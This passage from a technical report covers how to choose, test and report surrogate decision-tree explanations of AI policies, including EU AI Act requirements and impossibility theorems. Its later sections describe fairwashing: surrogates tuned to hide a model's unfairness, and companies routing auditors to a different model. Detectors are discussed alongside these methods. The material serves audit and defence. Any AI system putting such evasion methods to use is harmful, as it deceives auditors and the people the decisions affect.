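Guo and colleagues describe two such limits. Some readers extract only a blurred version of the information in the inputs, and an explanation helps them if it is easier to use than the inputs. Others form the right beliefs but choose inconsistently. A further limit is lack of access. An outside regulator who cannot run the network lacks the information that the proposition assumes, so a tree can give the regulator facts that reasoning alone would not.

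The framework has three quantities to estimate:

| Quantity | Comparison | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The best score possible with all the inputs, against the best possible with none | Past cases with known outcomes |
| Human-complementary value | The best score possible with all the inputs, against the best possible using only people's unaided decisions | The same, plus those decisions |
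| Behavioural value | People's actual scores with the explanation, against their scores without it | A randomised experiment |

In the vehicle example, the theoretic value is 9.5 for every tree, so the engineer can't use it to choose the tree's size. It is useful as a first check, because if it is close to zero, no explanation can improve the decision much. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate the best score possible with the explanation alone. The table above values each tree this way.

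### A biopsy decision and some experiments

Guo and colleagues' medical example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5, so a biopsy is the better choice when disease is more likely than not. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they put the theoretic value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available without any information about the patient.

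They then compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the disease. Two score the importance of each input, and two show a similar patient with either the same prediction or a different one. Similar patients were more informative than importance scores, but each kind of explanation alone was much less informative than the full inputs. The explanations also added little to the doctors' own decisions, which a rule had inferred from radiology reports. Most of the possible benefit would therefore have to come from helping doctors get more information from the X-rays, which only an experiment with doctors could measure.

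Experiments of this kind have been discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 370 results on decisions that people made with help from AI. About half of the results involved explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

The framework can help explain such results. In an earlier study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Unaided, they did little better than chance, so they had plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have come from the explanation's content. In a second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own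 judgements lacked, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

One of their tests varied the length of the explanation. They trained two language classifiers, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and a reader had to tell them apart using a list of one to five features from a sparse autoencoder. The information in the lists stopped growing after three features, but the reader's accuracy kept rising, with gains of 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points for one to five features. The reader was a language model standing in for a person, so the numbers may not carry over to people. Still, this reader did not do best with the shortest list that held nearly all the useful information, which is a reason to set the length by readers' results and not by information content alone.

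### Weighing errors against reading time

When errors and reading time have prices in the same unit, the engineer can add them up. Suppose a reader uses one of the four trees to anticipate 1,000 decisions, 10 of them in critical states. Each misprediction in an ordinary state costs 1, and each leaf costs 2 to read. The totals depend heavily on the cost of a critical misprediction:

| Leaves | Ordinary errors | Critical errors | Cost of reading | Total if a critical error costs 500 | Total if it costs 1 |
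|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 118.8 | 3 | 8 | 1,627 | 130 |
| 16 | 49.5 | 0.8 | 32 | 482 | **82** |
| 64 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 128 | **198** | 148 |
| 256 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 512 | 547 | 522 |

The 64-leaf tree is best if critical errors cost much more than ordinary ones, and the 16-leaf tree is best if they cost no more. The engineer doesn't need a precise figure, because the 64-leaf tree has the lowest total cost whenever a critical error costs between about 95 and 7,500. Managers who put that figure at 200 and 5,000 would choose the same tree.

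The totals assume that readers trace every tree correctly. If readers make more mistakes with larger trees, those trees lose some of their advantage.

A sum of costs can also recommend a tree that few people would defend. Suppose five supervisors share the same 1,000 decisions and each has to study the tree. Reading now adds 10 per leaf to the total, so with each critical error counted as 500, the 16-leaf tree totals about 610 and the 64-leaf tree about 710. Adding supervisors has changed the recommendation to the 16-leaf tree, which has eight times as many critical mispredictions. The sum lets the company trade staff time against the safety of people in the aisle.

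A hard limit prevents that trade. If the tree may be wrong in at most 2% of critical states, the smallest acceptable tree has 64 leaves however many people have to read it. A limit is the better choice when the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the saved time, when nobody can put a credible price on the harm, or when a single error is irreversible. Adding up the costs suits errors that are frequent, recoverable and paid for by the organisation that does the reading, such as wrong guesses about which shelf the vehicle will visit next.

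A hard error limit also implies a price for errors. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.5% means using a tree with 256 leaves instead of 64. The larger tree costs 384 more to read and prevents about 10 ordinary errors and 0.05 critical ones, so the change is worthwhile only if a critical error costs at least 7,500. Anyone who sets the stricter limit should be prepared to justify that figure.

The two methods also work together. The engineer can first discard the trees that exceed the limit in critical states and then choose the cheapest of the rest. If no tree meets the limit, the supervisor should not rely on the explanation for that decision and should stop the vehicle every time, or the company should use a simpler policy. (How many test states it takes to confirm that a tree meets its limit is a separate problem.)

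### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system while it is in use, which includes understanding its limitations and being able to override or stop it. Neither article sets a maximum error or length for an explanation.

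Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

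The machinery rules would probably cover the warehouse vehicle instead. The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of these articles, and the Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right excludes critical infrastructure, so it would not cover a controller for the power grid. It sets no numerical error limit either. Because it concerns one decision at a time, a single path through a decision tree would be closer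 to what it requires than the whole tree.

According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate later date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its supervision to explain their systems. The European Union again did not specify how accurate these explanations must be. Technical standards could still set numerical requirements, and the delay of those standards was one reason for the postponement.

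The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. The aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, but its summary of them gives no figure for how often an explanation may be wrong. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, lists these specifications alongside a proposed third issue of the agency's guidance on AI. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than a low error rate. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association also wants systems to be open to scrutiny after a failure, which is the investigator's task and the one for which average fidelity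 matters least.

A company that needs a number therefore has to derive one from its own oversight task and be ready to justify it.

### Whether a regulator can demand the impossible

Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capability, explanations that people can read, and negligible error. The proof starts with a system whose shortest exact description is too long for anyone to follow, so every readable explanation of it must be wrong somewhere. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap between the length of that description and the length of the explanation grows, but the theorem behind this step doesn't support it.

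That theorem bounds only the worst-case error. The bound is the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one, and it does not grow with the gap. For a policy with two actions, the bound amounts to a single wrong state. It is zero for a policy that outputs a continuous force, because two different forces can be arbitrarily close.

A policy can need a very long exact description even when a short one is right in almost every state. If we number the 1,048,576 states of the cart-pole grid in order, take a policy with one threshold, and reverse its action in 1,000 states chosen at random, an exact description of the new policy will usually need about 11,500 bits. Describing the original threshold takes 20 bits, and it is wrong in less than 0.1% of states. Enlarging the grid while reversing the same share of states can make the exact description arbitrarily long without changing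 the threshold's error.

A weaker version of the claim is true, because no framework can guarantee all three properties for every system. A regulator who allows every possible policy also allows ones like the coin-flip policy, which no short explanation can copy with a low average error. But this doesn't show that capable systems are the ones that are hard to explain. The coin-flip policy is complex and useless, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two optimal policies for the same task can differ greatly in complexity. Requiring the simpler one wouldn't reduce performance.

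Rao also suggests that Article 13's requirements may be contradictory, since it requires transparency from complex systems that must stay accurate. A theorem about length and error can't establish this, because Article 13 specifies neither. The recommendation to set stricter error limits for riskier uses is sensible. But as Rao notes, lower error requires a longer explanation, so a regulator who tightens the error limit may also have to allow a longer one.

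Suzuki and Wang's 2026 theorem links capability to complexity. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex task, good performance, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness. The theorem applies even to an explanation of how the system responds to one input. For example, if the right answer to a request takes 70,000 bits to describe and its surprisal under the system is 7,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation of the system's response needs at least 63,000 bits, apart from small terms. That is 9,000 characters at seven bits each.

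The theorem implies almost nothing about a single decision by a policy that chooses between two pushes, because the right push takes only about one bit to describe. It matters for systems with long outputs, such as language models, but even there nobody can compute the complexity of the right answers. Suzuki and Wang rely instead on the history of the field, in which programs wrote text poorly until very large models arrived.

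Their proof is sound where Rao's has a gap, but it covers only perfect faithfulness, so it doesn't apply to an explanation that is wrong even once in a million cases. A regulator therefore can't use either result to determine whether a 64-leaf tree can meet a 2% error limit in critical states for a particular vehicle, and needs a measured fidelity curve instead.

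## Testing the chosen explanation, and what to do when it fails

The error rates on a fidelity curve are estimated from a sample of states, so a tree that appears to meet a 2% limit may exceed it. Suppose a tree disagrees with the policy in a share *p* of critical states. The chance of finding no disagreements in *n* independent critical states is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An engineer who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Finding no disagreements in 300 critical states supports a limit of 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports 0.1%.

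A tree can also pass with a few disagreements if the test is larger:

| Disagreements found | States needed for a 2% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 240 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 315 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 525 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Small tests reject many good trees. The engineer's 64-leaf tree disagrees with the policy in 1% of critical states, well within the 2% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of matching the policy in all 150 states of a small test. In a test of 1,000 states, a tree can disagree up to 12 times and still pass, and the same tree passes about 79% of the time.

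The states also have to be independent. Ten consecutive states from each of 30 encounters with a person may count for little more than 30 states, which would support a limit of only 10%, so it is safer to take one critical state from each run. If one decision in 100 is critical, collecting 300 critical states in ordinary operation takes about 30,000 decisions, so setting them up in a simulator is usually quicker.

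### Trees that pass by luck

An engineer who tests many trees will eventually find one that passes by chance. A tree with a true error rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing a test on 150 states with no errors. With 20 such trees whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of trees. For a 1% limit, a clean test then needs about 440 states for 4 trees, 600 for 20 and 760 for 100. The engineer can avoid the correction by using one set of states to choose a tree and a fresh set to test only that tree.

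Alternatively, the engineer can fix the order of the tests in advance, from the largest tree to the smallest, and stop at the first failure. The engineer can then use the smallest tree that passed, without correcting for multiple tests. A bad tree can be accepted only if the first bad tree in the order passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. If a tree fails and is repaired, it needs new test states, because the repair used the old ones.

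### Changed conditions and deliberate searches

These limits hold only for the conditions the test sampled. Farooq and Iqbal point out that their drone results assume starting positions spread evenly over the grid. Drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary could behave differently.

If the same kinds of state still occur but in different proportions, the engineer can calculate the most that the disagreement rate could rise. If no kind of state becomes more than five times as common, the rate can rise at most fivefold, so a tree with 0.2% disagreement would stay within 1%. This limit doesn't cover kinds of state that were missing from the test. If a warehouse vehicle has only run on dry floors, the tree needs a separate test on wet floors.

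Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare disagreements between the explanation and the policy. If the explanation is a tree, its thresholds are known, so the engineer can query the policy on both sides of each one. The engineer can also test an equal number of states from every leaf, including leaves that ordinary runs seldom reach. Another method is to start from a state where the tree and the policy agree and change one input at a time until they disagree. A single disagreement disproves a claim that the explanation is never wrong, but states chosen in these ways can't show how often it is wrong in normal operation.

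### How a faithful surrogate can hide unfairness

A company can pass all of these tests with a surrogate that it picked to hide something. *Fairwashing* demonstrates this on two models that make predictions about people, one about income and one about reoffending. It measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Its method, LaundryML, changes what CORELS minimises to

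(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

A larger β makes the rule list look fairer at the expense of fidelity. The researchers produced 50 lists for each of 12 settings on each dataset. Among the lists with at most half of the model's unfairness, they picked the one with the highest fidelity:

| Prediction | Groups | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the list | Fidelity of the list |
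|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The reoffending list would fail most fidelity limits, but the income list might pass. Gender was the second most influential input in the income model but the least influential in the income list.

Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate, because the list only has to match the model's answer for one person. For each of the 2,634 women in the study whom the model had predicted to have low incomes, LaundryML found a list that gave the same answer and showed no unfairness among similar people.

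A surrogate can hide a difference between groups while disagreeing with the model on only a few cases. Suppose a model assesses equal numbers of men and women and approves 10 percentage points fewer of the women. A surrogate that approves an extra 10% of all the women, but otherwise matches the model, shows no gap and still has 95% fidelity. Limiting disagreement separately for each group makes the gap much harder to hide. If the surrogate disagrees with the model on at most 1% of each group, the gap it shows can differ from the model's by at most two percentage points.

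Testing an explanation on fresh cases doesn't reveal that it understates a model's unfairness. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) made formulas that showed less than half of the original models' unfairness on four datasets. The formulas still agreed with the models in more than 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% of cases, and the results were similar for people whose data hadn't been used to fit them. One formula that matched a neural network in 95% of cases also matched three other kinds of model in 93% to 95%. A company could therefore keep using a misleading explanation after updating its model.

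Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If every such surrogate shows nearly as much unfairness as the model, the company has little room to pick one that makes the model look fairer. The same check would work for a vehicle, by calculating the largest number of braking failures that a 98%-faithful tree could leave out.

### Detecting a misleading surrogate

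Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, developed a detector that compares the surrogate's errors in the two groups. An honest surrogate tends to make similar errors in both. One that hides a gap has to add approvals in one group or remove them in the other. The detector, FRAUD-Detect, works as follows:

1. For each group, measure how often the surrogate reproduces the model's approvals and how often it turns refusals into approvals.
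2. Calculate the divergence between the two groups' rates.
3. Flag the surrogate if the divergence is above a threshold.

In one test on reoffending data, halving the unfairness a tree showed quadrupled the divergence. The detector's threshold matters a lot when the company knows about the detector. For a model with a gap of 21.4 points, a threshold of 0.2 let through a surrogate that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection still showed a gap of 10.7 points.

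Even an honest surrogate can understate a gap. If it reproduces 95% of approvals and wrongly approves 5% of refusals in both groups, a real gap of 20 points appears as 18. A small understatement is therefore no proof of dishonesty. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that an imperfect surrogate will inevitably fit some groups better than others. A surrogate whose errors differ between groups can also show the true gap or exaggerate it, so Shamsabadi and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the model is unfair is too strong as a general claim.

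All of these comparisons assume the auditor is querying the model that customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that connects its audit interface to a different, more acceptable model. It proves that an auditor who sees only that interface cannot detect the switch. The auditor needs a second source of data that the company doesn't control, such as decisions collected from users.

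The two sources needn't match perfectly. In one experiment, the auditor had to guess each person's gender from their name and was right 94.2% of the time. Checking 127 decisions against the second source still detected the manipulation 70% of the time. Wrong guesses alone would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, so an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should suspect manipulation at around 13 mismatches. The company must not supply the estimate of the guesses' accuracy, because it could overstate the expected number of mismatches to hide the manipulation. For the warehouse vehicle, an inspector could compare the answers from the company's test interface with actions that an independent recorder logged on the warehouse floor.

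### Misleading explanations and trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a misleading explanation changes what people decide. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most favored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

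The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, along with three explanations of it. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so some students could see exactly how it worked. They showed each of 41 students either the model or one explanation, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would deploy the model |
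|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 70% or more. All three explanations would pass a 3% limit on disagreement. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

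As in Rudin's rearrest example, the misleading explanations were accurate because the inputs were correlated, and facts such as home ownership can stand in for race and gender. Ordinary test cases can't reveal that an explanation is misleading in this way, because the correlated facts change together. An auditor can change only a defendant's recorded race and check whether the model's answer changes.

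Lakkaraju and Bastani propose letting readers choose how to divide up the explanation. A judge could ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get a separate set of rules for each race. Of six other students who could explore the model this way, only one trusted it. That is encouraging, but with only six people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

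### Why a proof about a tree may not cover the network

Engineers often distil a network into a tree because software can prove things about the tree. Such a proof covers the network only where the two agree. Farooq and Iqbal calculate how much the difference could matter. Until their first disagreement, the tree and the network behave identically. In a run of *H* steps with a disagreement rate of ε, the chance of any disagreement is at most *H* × ε, so

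network's chance of an accident ≤ tree's chance of an accident + *H* × ε.

The trees had 97.9% fidelity and the runs lasted 200 steps, so the second term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. For the second term to add at most one percentage point of risk over 200 steps, the tree and the policy could disagree on at most one decision in 20,000. Confirming that rate would require testing about 60,000 independent states and finding no disagreements.

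Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly. The model built from the trees gave a 0.3% chance of a collision, and the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes. The difference was larger for capturing all the targets, which the model gave a 43.8% chance and the networks did in 48.2% of episodes. The simulated collision rate is good evidence about the networks, but the proof does not strengthen it, and it applies only to the starting conditions in the simulation.

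Proving something about the network itself takes much longer than proving it about a tree. In their 2018 tests on Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a game state could change before the player's action changed. This took under three seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a network, a specialised solver took 12 to 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

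A proof about the tree can cover the network if someone also proves a limit on how much the two differ in every relevant state. Suppose a solver proves that the tree never drives a vehicle faster than 1.2 metres per second near people, and that the network's speed there is always within 0.2 metres per second of the tree's. The network then never exceeds 1.4 metres per second near people. An average difference of 0.2, or a maximum of 0.2 found by sampling, would not be enough to prove this.

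Proofs about decision trees also rely on assumptions. Bastani and colleagues proved in 1.5 seconds that a decision tree balancing a pole on a cart would keep it upright, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and assumes simplified physics.

### When no readable explanation meets the limit

If the 64-leaf tree fails its test and the 256-leaf tree is too long for its readers, the engineer can still try to repair the explanation without changing the policy.

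**Listing exceptions** works when the disagreements lie close together. After the solver found the flaw in their Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top that picks a safer action in the region where the tree failed. They ran the solver again and it found no other failures. An engineer explaining a network can add a question in the same way, with the network's action as the answer. But if the tree were wrong in 1% of the cart-pole grid's 1,048,576 states, with no pattern, listing those states would take about 85,000 bits, compared with 640 for the tree.

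The engineer can instead **mark regions where the explanation does not apply**. Crowded states held 68% of the drone trees' disagreements. If those states made up a fifth of all states, excluding them would lower the disagreement rate from 2.1% across all states to 0.84% across the rest. The reader has to be able to recognise the marked region and know what to do there, such as stopping the vehicle. This would not help a supervisor who mainly needs predictions for crowded aisles.

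**Explaining one region at a time** keeps each part short. Someone checking how the vehicle behaves near people could get a small tree for those states alone. The reader should choose the region, because a company could choose one where its system looks good. Each regional tree needs its own test, so testing ten regions with a 1% limit takes at least 3,000 states, and more after correcting for ten tests.

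An explanation can also **add detail in layers**. The reader starts with a tree of four leaves and can open any leaf to see the further questions beneath it. This is easy if the small tree is a pruned version of the large one. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method records each accepted cut and its measured effect, which would let a reader see what each simplification changed. Every layer should show its own error rate, because some readers will stop at the first.

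If none of these is enough, the engineer can train the policy again to make it easier to explain. **Tree regularisation** adds a penalty to the network's training:

task loss + λ × average number of questions in a tree that copies the network.

Training adjusts a network in small steps, but the number of questions changes in jumps, so the method uses a second network to produce a smooth estimate of that number. A larger λ gives a policy that a smaller tree can copy, possibly with a lower return. The drop in return may be small, since two optimal policies for one task can differ greatly in complexity. But the result is a new policy, so someone has to repeat the policy's safety tests as well as the tests of the explanation.

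Changing the teacher can have the same effect. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a cart-pole tree would always settle back to upright after a small disturbance. Neither their network nor the tree distilled from it had this property, although both had perfect returns. They then distilled a standard engineering controller instead, and the resulting three-node tree had the property.

If the surrogate tree is deployed in place of the original policy, it no longer has to match that policy, and any proof about the tree applies to the system in use. The tree still has to perform well enough. If it doesn't, the remaining options are to withhold approval or to approve the original system only where the explanation meets its limit, such as in aisles closed to people.

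### Should the policy have been readable from the start?

Rudin advises using readable models for high-stakes decisions, which would avoid the need for an inexact explanation. If an explanation matches a black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't rely on it unless they can tell which cases those are. The organisation also has to check two models, the black box and its explanation, instead of one. Rudin adds that for many problems a large number of different models perform about equally well, so at least one is probably readable.

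The fairwashing experiments strengthen this argument. When many surrogates are about equally faithful, a company can choose the one that makes its model look best. If the company uses a readable model instead, the auditor can read the model that makes the decisions.

The main reply is that readable models sometimes perform much worse. Lakkaraju and Bastani make this point about complex models in general, and Ringer and Tokic give examples from simulated robots. They allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves, already far more than most people would read:

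| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

These trees copied networks, so a better tree of the same size may exist, but the results show that an organisation can't assume one is available.

Another reply is that a black box may help find the readable model. Bastani and colleagues reached the maximum cart-pole return of 200 by distilling a network into a tree, while a method that learned a tree by trial and error had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 training runs. They argue that networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because simple policies can't do the task. This supports using the network as a teacher and deploying the tree. However, Vos and Verwer's later method trains good cart-pole trees directly, so a network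 is not always necessary.

Rudin's advice also comes too late for someone investigating a network that has already caused an accident. A readable model does not guarantee good oversight either, since people in the apartment-price experiments were sometimes worse at correcting a model's mistakes when they could see its weights.

The reasonable course is to train a readable policy first and compare its return with the network's. If the two are close, the organisation has little reason to accept the extra risk of an inexact explanation. If the network is much better, the organisation should state how much performance it would lose by using the readable policy, so that whoever approves the system can judge whether the network's advantage is worth that risk.

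### What to report with an explanation

A reader can't judge an explanation from its fidelity score alone. For the warehouse vehicle's 64-leaf tree, an adequate report might contain the following (the test results are invented):

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Controller version 3.2, which always takes its most likely action |
| Explanation | One tree with 64 leaves and six questions per decision |
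| Purpose and limit | Approval; at most 2% disagreement in critical states |
| Test in critical states | 10 disagreements in 1,000 states, one from each run; 95% upper limit of 1.7% |
| Test in ordinary states | 2% disagreement, reported separately |
| How the tree was chosen | From four sizes, using different states from those in the test |
| Conditions | Dry floors and normal lighting; wet floors not tested |
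| Worst known errors | In three states, the tree predicts braking but the vehicle drives on |
| Groups | Disagreement for people walking and people in wheelchairs, listed separately |
| Regions left out | The loading bay, where the supervisor should stop the vehicle |
| Other possible explanations | Braking failures shown by other trees with similar fidelity |
| Proofs | The tree always brakes for a person within two metres; not proved for the network |
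| Readers | Six operators traced 20 decisions each and got 112 of 120 right |
| Independence | An outside inspector ran the test and compared the answers with vehicle logs |

The report should also list the states where the tree and the policy disagreed, so that others can look for patterns the engineer missed. The report applies only to the version of the policy tested, so any retraining requires a new test.
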